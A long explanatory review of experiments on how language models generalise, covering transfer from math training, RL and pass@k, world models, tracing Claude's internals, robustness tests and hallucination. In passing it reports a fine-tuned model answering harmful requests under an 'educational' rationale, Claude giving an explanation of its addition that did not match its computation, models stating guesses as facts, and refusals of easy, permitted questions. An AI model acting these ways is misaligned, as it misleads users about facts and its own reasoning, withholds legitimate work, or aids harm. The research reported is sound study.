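Language models' scores on different tests might rise together because one ability supports many others, or because developers work on many abilities at once. Researchers can separate these explanations by training a model on one subject and testing it on others. They can also examine and alter parts of a network to see what its answers depend on. These experiments test causes directly, which comparing finished models can't do. But nearly all of them require access to a model's weights, so most of the evidence comes from small open models rather than GPT or Grok.

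### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems only. Qwen3-14B-Base is an open base model (one that has only been pre-trained) with 14 billion weights, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. One copy learned to imitate worked solutions written by a larger model (supervised fine-tuning). The other learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

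| Average score on four tests of | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Everyday language tasks | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for reinforcement learning in the second row, but the four scores behind it average 51.0%.)

Reinforcement learning improved all three groups of scores, while imitation cut the scores on everyday language tasks by more than half. The gains in other reasoning are less impressive than they look, because much of them came from a single planning test. Both trained copies rose from 10.7% to over 65% on that test without any practice in planning, so the base model's low score may partly reflect a failure to answer in the expected form. On the other three tests, which cover science, programming and medicine, the average rose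 from 36.6% to 46.2% with reinforcement learning and only to 37.5% with imitation.

A likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning strengthens responses the model already produces, whereas imitation pushes the model towards another model's way of writing. Huan and colleagues compared each copy with the original and found that reinforcement learning had changed the model's internal activity and token probabilities less than imitation had. They saw the same divide among more than 20 open models, although those models also differed in many other ways.

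Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that some experimenters stopped imitation training too soon. They trained the same base model on about 20,000 solutions and also got weak transfer after a single pass. Over eight passes, scores in programming, science and following instructions fell, then rose above their starting level. The table gives results after all eight passes.

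| Training examples | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Mathematics, with written reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Mathematics, final summaries only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Countdown, with written reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

Countdown is a simple game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training the model on examples of reasoning about this game helped it more in programming and science than training it on real mathematics solutions without the reasoning. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned procedures that are useful in any subject, such as checking a step and backing out of a dead end. The training also made the model more likely to answer harmful requests, sometimes after it wrote in its reasoning that the purpose was educational.

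Transfer also depends on the base model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Google's Gemma with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems, and the two models' scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. They also found that imitation damaged a wide range of abilities, but they made only one and a half passes through the examples, and Ren and colleagues would expect low scores that early in training.

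*When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model got better at mathematics after training on any one of four subjects, but its logic and puzzle scores rose mainly when it trained on logic and puzzles. *DeReason* (2026) finds that a small base model learns more from imitation than from reinforcement learning once it has enough examples, because it is poor at finding good solutions by itself.

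These results partly support each of the two explanations for why scores rise together. Reasoning procedures seem to carry over between subjects, but we can't tell from a gain in mathematics whether another ability has improved, or by how much.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reasoning models owe much of their strength to reinforcement learning, so it matters whether this training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Researchers often study this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then for that problem

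pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a benchmark is the average over all its problems. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Afterwards, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts (k) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 256 | over 99% | 50% |

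Training has nearly tripled the score on a single attempt, but with ten attempts the original model does better, because it sometimes solves B.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models with 7 to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning. The models with reinforcement learning solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and overtook them in mathematics, and results were much the same in programming and problems with images. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its counterpart with reinforcement learning when each had 128 attempts.

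A model with that many attempts may guess the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Luck is even less plausible in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests. The researchers concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions already within its reach and does not give it fundamentally new ways of reasoning.

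Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, raised the score at every number of attempts. This is compatible with the results of Huan and colleagues. Reinforcement learning stays close to what the model already does, which protects its other skills but may also limit what it learns. Imitation can introduce methods the model would not have found, but it risks overwriting skills the model already has.

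Reliability and ability are harder to tell apart in long tasks. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof in about one attempt in a million. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will complete the proof in 12% of attempts. The base model could already do every step, but in practice nobody would have got the proof from it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would also produce a solution eventually, so they limited the number of attempts to realistic values.

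Later studies found exceptions. Cheng and colleagues confirmed the pattern on most mathematics tests but not on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the base model rarely solved. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen's BoxNet score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts.

They also compared the methods the model used before and after training, with 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear in the base model's 16. On one programming problem, all the base model's answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, a standard technique that avoids most of those comparisons. Qwen's pre-training data almost certainly included binary search, so the later training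 probably taught the model when to use it. Sixteen answers are also too few to establish that a method is new, because a method the base model used 2% of the time would be missing from 72% of such samples.

How the training works helps explain the exceptions. If a model makes eight attempts at a problem and all of them fail, none beats the average, and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained three small models on invented tasks that combined several skills. Some models could carry out each skill reliably but still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution. After a modest number of worked examples that combined the skills, reinforcement learning led to large gains. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that a reward for partial progress can even teach behaviour that the base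 model almost never shows.

What reinforcement learning adds therefore depends on the starting model and the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls the evidence that it only sharpens existing abilities "decisive", but the experiment behind that claim used one model and 30 problems. Yue and colleagues more cautiously limited their conclusion to current methods and suggested that longer training, or training over many turns of interaction with an environment, might do more. OpenAI and SpaceXAI now train their models to carry out long tasks with tools, which is closer to the training Yue and colleagues suggested. This may not be enough, since *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) reports that post-training also narrows the range of problems that such agents can solve.

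### World models and shortcuts

A model that gets the right answers may have a world model, an internal representation of how a situation works that it can use to make predictions in new cases. Or it may rely on shortcuts that work only in familiar cases. Board games are good for testing which it has, because researchers know exactly what the model would have to represent.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games of Othello, in which players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they trap. The training data listed only the squares where players had moved, without the rules, the layout of the board or the colours of the discs. Yet the network's top predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It had not memorised the games, because a new network trained without any games that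 began with a certain opening move, about a quarter of possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

The researchers then trained a small program, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% with the same method on an untrained network. A probe can show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers altered the activity until the probe's output changed to a disc of the other colour on one square. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it was using this information to choose moves.

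Probes can also miss information. The simplest type, a linear probe, failed when it had to identify discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a linear probe works well when it has to identify which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. The network represented the board differently from how the first researchers had assumed.

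Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, set a harder test. A network with a real world model, they argue, should use it when it learns a related task from a few examples. They trained a network with 109 million weights on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which follows from Newton's law of gravitation:

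F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network's force predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted these predictions, and it found a different one for each of five sets of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

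Vafa and colleagues found a similar weakness in Othello. When they trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced one with some discs wrong but exactly the right legal moves. It had learned as much about the board as its original task required. That learning still helped on a new task, judging which colour had more discs. A network that had learned to predict moves scored 95.6%, while an identical one without that training scored 75.4%. Neither "world model" nor "shortcuts" fully describes a network that represents much of the board and reuses what it has learned.

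Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on gravity to choices in the experiment. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The network therefore started training with no information about which positions were close together, and it never learned an accurate map of space. Without one, it couldn't work out the distances that Newton's law requires.

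Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small errors during training, so that it would learn to recover from its own mistakes. What it learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100, it represented the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, much as Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton. It represented the force almost perfectly when given only the last two, which are enough to estimate the planet's position and velocity, the only information about the past that Newton's theory requires.

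The version based on ellipses made better long-range predictions, so training a network only to predict did not favor Newton's theory. That theory is more valuable because it also applies to problems other than orbits. Liu and colleagues got it by restricting the network's input, and they knew which restriction to try because they already knew the law. They used probes to look for the force and did not repeat the harder test of whether the network would apply it to a new task.

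### Tracing computation inside Claude

Networks for Othello and orbits are far simpler than a model that answers questions in ordinary language. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the company. They considered its individual neurons too hard to interpret, so they built a substitute model with 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable idea such as Texas. They traced which features influenced which others on the way to an answer. Because the substitute only approximates Claude, they checked the result by suppressing or activating the same features in Claude itself.

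In one test, the researchers prompted Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, an intermediate step that Claude would not have needed if it had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model output "Sacramento". They also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model used reasoning and a shortcut at the same time.

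Lindsey and colleagues next studied rhyme. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, although Anthropic says its researchers had expected the model to write word by word without much forethought. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed. In a test on 25 other poems, they activated features for a word of their choice at the end of the first line, and Claude ended the next line with that word 70% of the time. This weakens the explanation that Bubeck's team gave for GPT-4's planning failures, since a model that produces one word at a time can still prepare a later one. But the researchers found features for upcoming rhymes in only about half the poems they examined, and a rhyme is only a few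 words ahead.

Claude added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, in which 6 + 9 makes 15 and the 1 carries over. Claude had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but it had learned to add in a separate process that nobody designed. Its explanation was therefore poor evidence of how it had computed the answer.

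Written reasoning can still be useful. Claude gave its explanation after it had answered, whereas a reasoning model writes its steps first and can use them, as GPT-6 Astra did with its notes on games. Researchers have to test whether a particular step affected the answer.

Claude reused the two routes for addition widely. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in references to scientific articles. For example, adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal *Polymer* began, gives 1995, the year volume 36 appeared. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, Claude changed the year to 1998. A mechanism that applies in such different contexts is more general than a memorised answer, even if it isn't the method in textbooks.

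The researchers selected the examples from their successes. They estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures only a small part of what the model does. The study shows that two-step reasoning and planning can happen inside a language model, but not how often. The prompts were also short and easy, and tracing a proof that takes thousands of tokens would be much harder.

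### From small models to GPT and Grok

Positive results from small models carry over to larger ones better than negative results do. The Othello experiment refutes the general claim that a network trained to predict sequences can learn only surface patterns. The failure on orbits shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a deeper theory, but a larger network with different data might have found one. The training text of GPT and Grok also includes Newton's law and many worked examples of its use, an advantage the orbit network lacked.

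Size can change the outcome of training even between similar models. When Ren and colleagues trained two Qwen models on the same mathematics examples, the programming score of the 14-billion-weight model rose by 17.6 percentage points and that of the 8-billion-weight model by only 1.9. They found that weaker models tend to copy the length of the reasoning without learning the procedures in it. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did. If these trends continue, experiments on small models underestimate how well the largest ones generalise, but only tests on the largest models could confirm this.

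Outsiders mostly can't run those tests, because OpenAI and SpaceXAI keep the weights of their leading models private. Researchers need the weights to probe or change a model's internal activity, and they need the base model to find out which problems it could solve before reinforcement learning.

Vafa and colleagues could not retrain OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they tested them with prompts. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without saying that these values were forces. Within one solar system, the force multiplied by the squared distance from the sun is constant, so anyone who noticed this could calculate every missing value from a single known one. Most of the models' predictions were poor. Newton's law was surely in the training data of all three, so they may have failed to recognise that it applied, or they may have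 recognised it and made mistakes while writing out 450 numbers. It is impossible to tell which from the answers alone, but a company with access to the model's internal activity could investigate.

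## Controlled tests of errors and weaknesses

Outsiders can test a model without access to its weights by changing one feature of a question and checking whether the answer changes as it should. A model that can add the prices of three shirts should do as well with hats. Researchers have used such tests since 2023 to look for weaknesses that a high average score can hide. The newest models have largely overcome some of the early weaknesses. They still misread images, and they sometimes fail questions they usually get right or present guesses as facts. Their weights also don't change as they work.

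### Changed numbers and reversed facts

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from a popular test of school mathematics into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. A model that had learned the method should do equally well on every version. Smaller models often lost several points when the numbers changed, while GPT-4o's average score stayed almost the same.

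Adding an irrelevant clause lowered scores much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is still 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Such clauses lowered the score of OpenAI's o1-preview by 17.5 points and that of one small model by more than 65.

The best current models are far more robust. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on groups of four similar questions, with four attempts at each. On simple mathematical and symbolic tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra had a 98.3% chance of getting all 16 answers in a group right. The old failure still occurs, however. In 8% of all wrong answers in the study, models answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. For instance, some gave the textbook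 answer to a well-known riddle even though its key condition had changed.

Another early weakness was that models often could not reverse a fact they had learned. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. Across many celebrities, it named the parent 79% of the time and the child only 33%. They also trained models on invented facts, such as that a named person had composed a fictional piece of music. When they asked who had composed the piece, the correct name was no more likely than a random one. The problem affects only facts stored in the weights, because a model can easily reverse a statement that appears in its input.

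It is less clear whether the newest models still have this weakness. The Cruise example is now so well known that their training data almost certainly states it in both directions, and a model with a search tool could look up the answer anyway. But pre-training still teaches models to predict text in the order it appears, so a rare fact always stated in one direction may remain hard to recall in the other. Training GPT-6 or Grok 4.7 on newly invented facts stated in one direction, then testing recall in the other, would settle the question.

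### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known criticism of reasoning models is *The Illusion of Thinking*, published by researchers at Apple in June 2025 (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). It tested them on four puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping coloured checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river and rearranging blocks.

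"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning on puzzles of varying size, and made a similar comparison with two DeepSeek models. On the easiest puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On harder ones, reasoning helped. Beyond a certain size, every model scored zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

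Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists Claude Opus as co-author. Lawsen later called the reply a joke that had got out of hand. It contains mistakes, but two of its objections were serious. One was that the longest solutions would exceed the models' output limits. Apple limited Claude to 64,000 tokens, and the table assumes ten tokens per move.

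| Discs | Fewest moves | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

No model could have written out the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs within its output limit, so a score of zero there is uninformative. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that would print the moves, models wrote a correct one. But the output limit doesn't explain failures at eight or ten discs, where the solution would have fitted easily.

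The other objection was that some of the river puzzles had no solution. Under the rules, six or more pairs of people cannot all cross in a boat that holds three, yet Apple counted these cases as failures. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with only solvable puzzles, and models solved versions with more than 100 pairs. They also removed the output limit on the Tower of Hanoi by having models solve it a few moves at a time, but the models still began to fail at around eight discs.

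Apple's result still shows that these models made mistakes when they wrote out every step of a long procedure themselves. A small error rate on each move could explain this without a sudden loss of reasoning. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has a 77% chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs without an error, a 36% chance with ten and practically no chance with 15. The models also reasoned less on the hardest puzzles, which is more difficult to explain this way, though a person might also give up on writing out a thousand moves.

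Better organisation can prevent these errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They had a small GPT model choose one move at a time and took repeated votes on each move. People designed this division of labour, so the result is stronger evidence about the complete system than about the model. Current GPT and Grok models can usually also write and run a program to solve the puzzle.

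### Defining a concept and using it

A student who can explain a rhyme scheme can normally recognise one. Exams for people depend on this connection, but Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that it may not hold for language models. The name refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In their best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that it did not.

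The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. The researchers then measured each model's errors in using the concepts it had defined correctly, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 each for producing and editing them. On a yes-or-no question, where guessing is wrong half the time, 0.55 means a wrong answer about 27% of the time.

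This is good evidence that a correct definition was a poor guide to what those models could do. It is weaker evidence that their understanding was unlike a person's, since some students can also recite a definition and not apply it. Only one of the seven, DeepSeek-R1, was a reasoning model, so the rates probably don't describe current systems.

Kelly and colleagues found a related inconsistency in 2026. Models made 132 errors while carrying out a simple text procedure, and in 42 of these the model worked out the correct result but then wrote a different final answer. The smallest, fastest models made 111 of the 132 errors, so such errors are now rare in the leading models.

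### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers published in November 2026, is the most useful current test of basic reliability. Its 544 questions form 136 groups of four, and each group tests one skill with different names, wording or pictures. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

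The researchers tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but no Grok models. Each model answered every question six times, without tools. If it was right five times, its score for a single attempt was 5/6, or 83%. To measure consistency, the researchers calculated the chance that four attempts picked from the six would all be correct. With five right answers and one wrong, five of the 15 ways to pick four attempts avoid the wrong one, so the chance is 5/15, or 33%. They multiplied the results for the four questions in a group to get the chance that all 16 attempts would be correct.

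| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one question, all right | 16 attempts across a group, all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
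| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt, but averaged only 86% when all 16 attempts had to succeed. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the first measure and 29.4 points behind on the last. (Part of that gap comes from refusals. Without them and a few unfinished answers, Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4%.)

How far consistency falls below single-attempt accuracy depends on whether a model fails the same questions every time. Suppose two models each answer 97.5% of questions correctly on a single attempt. The first always fails the same 2.5%, with each failed question in a different group, and the second makes mistakes at random.

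| Measure | Same failures every time | Random failures |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Four attempts at one question, all right | 97.5% | 0.975⁴ ≈ 90% |
| 16 attempts across a group, all right | 90% | 0.975¹⁶ ≈ 67% |

GPT-6.2 Astra closely resembles the first model. Given four attempts at a question, it got at least one right 97.9% of the time, only 0.1 points better than with one attempt. The exam therefore contains about a dozen questions that the model almost never answers correctly, so asking it again or taking a vote among its answers would hardly help. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the 16-attempt score came from questions that a model failed every time and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

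This pattern weakens Kelly and colleagues' conclusion that leading models rarely fail for lack of the underlying ability. They base it on the top models getting at least one of the 16 attempts right in practically every group, but a model can do that while failing three of the four questions every time. In one group on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three questions together produced only 11. The models evidently had some of the skill, but something about that one question caused most of them to fail.

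The exam also overstates how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Nearly all of the 18 models came out after the questions were complete, so the researchers did not choose the questions to trip those models.

The questions were harder for people than the title suggests. People with only pen and paper got 90.8% right on a single attempt, typically taking about a minute. GPT-6.2 Astra did better. The researchers did not measure human consistency. If people's mistakes were random, their chance of getting 16 answers right in a row would be only about 21%, though someone who knew that a mistake would have serious consequences could slow down and check. The exam is therefore good evidence that models make surprising mistakes, but it doesn't establish that people are more reliable on the same questions.

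### Visual errors

About 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* came from misreading an image. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) or miscounted (23%). Of 303 counting errors, 173 were off by one or had a single wrong element. Models repeatedly had trouble with overlapping objects, such as keys on a ring. These causes were assigned by an AI model, Claude Fable 5.2, but a second model from another company put the share of visual errors at 72%.

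Extra reasoning helps much less with images than with text. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its 16-attempt score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual tasks. This is likely because a model can recheck a calculation by writing it out again, but if it has misread a picture, more writing builds on the same mistake.

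People found different questions hard than the models did. Of the broad categories in the initial pool of questions, people did worst on mathematics and symbol manipulation, with 76% correct, and best on vision, with 84%. The models' scores ranked in the opposite order, from 98% on mathematics down to 83% on vision. People also made some errors associated with chatbots. When the researchers asked about an event that had never happened, three of four people named a real treaty.

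*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports a much wider gap between people and models on tasks that require a viewer to scan a picture or follow a line through it. Three people averaged 96.1% on 85 questions. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, got nine right, or 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. None of the six models correctly counted a set of tangled loops, which the three people did every time.

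These scores are from July 2026 and may already be out of date. On the visual part of *Humanity's First Exam*, the 16-attempt score rose from 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released less than three months later. The visual part has only 51 groups, so the size of that gain is uncertain. Claude also improved, from 30.5% for Fable 5.1 to 62.4% for Fable 5.2. Vision is still the most common source of easy mistakes, but given these gains it doesn't look like a fixed limit.

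### Why models make up facts

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked a DeepSeek model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Their explanation begins with pre-training. They compare writing a true statement with an apparently easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Half the statements in this imaginary test are valid and half are random errors. A language model can do the sorting if it labels a statement valid whenever it gives that statement a probability above a cut-off of 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

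error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid answers and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training data. Pre-training tends to make δ small.

Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364. Each date's probability is 1/365, just below the cut-off, so the model labels every date invalid. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half the test. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a random guess among 365 dates is wrong.

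This explains why models rarely get national capitals wrong but often invent birthdays. Capitals appear many times in the training data. A birthday may appear only once, in an obituary, and follows no pattern that a model could use to infer it. The theory predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pre-trained model will invent at least about 20% of its answers about birthdays, even if every training document is accurate.

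Some false statements have other causes. In ten trials, the same DeepSeek model counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which contains one. The model receives the word as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as separate letters. A DeepSeek reasoning model spelled the word out and counted correctly, so this well-known failure was already avoidable in 2025.

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", so the theory does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scoring discourages this answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance, and the other gives partial credit at most. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right improves the expected score.

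A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs three. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − 3 × (1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is positive only if p is above 75%.

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, three-point penalty | Best choice with the penalty |
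|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | Say "I don't know" |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |

In general, a penalty of L points makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L).

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's ranking can depend on the scoring method. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranked higher on accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate.

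They also tested a simple remedy on Grok 4 and three other models. Each model answered every question twice, and the system replaced the answer with "I don't know" if the two answers disagreed. Grok 4's wrong answers fell from about 47% to 15%, but its correct answers also fell, from 49% to 36%, so a company that wanted the highest accuracy score would reject the remedy.

Telling the models the scoring rules did not fully solve the problem. When the instructions described scoring equivalent to a three-point penalty, all four models still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question. They were more confident than their accuracy justified, which suggests that changing the scoring rules won't help much unless developers also train models to judge how likely they are to be right. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting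 hallucination as a problem for the whole field, but anyone can check the arithmetic on penalties.

### Current hallucination rates

Grok's measured rate varies greatly with the test. Grok 4's 47% comes from obscure questions with a single correct answer. SpaceXAI reports much lower figures from an internal test that counts unsupported or made-up claims in answers to requests for information. Grok 4.6 made such claims in 1.7% of responses, slightly worse than Grok 4.5's 0.98%, although it was better at most kinds of work. The rate was 1.1% for GPT-5.5 and 3.4% for Claude Opus 4.8.

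*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), an independent test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, gives a clearer picture of progress. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer does not lower it. When the test came out in November 2025, Grok 4 had the most correct answers, but Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best net scores were only slightly above zero. By the time of GPT-5.5, Artificial Analysis listed a top score of 33, and GPT-6 Astra later reached 44.

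Most of this improvement seems to come from greater knowledge. The highest share of correct answers rose from 57% for GPT-5.5 to 67% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 79% for Fable 5.2, although the 79% figure comes from a revised version of the test.

Models have improved less evenly at admitting when they don't have an answer. GPT-6.2 Astra gives a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it fails to answer correctly, while Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at only 4% on the same measure. Both are leading models from the same few months, so the difference probably reflects how their developers trained them to handle uncertainty. A low rate does not prove knowledge, because a model can achieve one by declining nearly every question. Artificial Analysis once listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, in first place with 1%.

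### Learning after training ends

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so it does not retain facts it looks up or learn lastingly from its mistakes the way a person may. Grok 4.6, for example, came out in August 2026. According to SpaceXAI, its pre-training data ended in January and its supplemental training used data from as late as June. It can use newer information only if that information is in its input, perhaps from a search tool. This limitation is why GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage in the ten-domain definition of AGI.

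Continuing to train the model as it works could remedy this, but new training can damage old knowledge because many facts share the same weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a small model new facts, then retested it on general questions it had been able to answer. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights. The drop was 71% with a common method that trains a small set of added weights, and 11% with their own method, which changed only the memory entries most specific to the new facts. That is a large improvement, but a product would have to absorb new information every day for years, and small losses could accumulate.

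Companies also have practical reasons to be cautious about models that learn from each customer. They would need either separate weights for every customer or some way to keep one customer's secrets out of another's answers. They would also have to repeat their safety tests as the weights changed.

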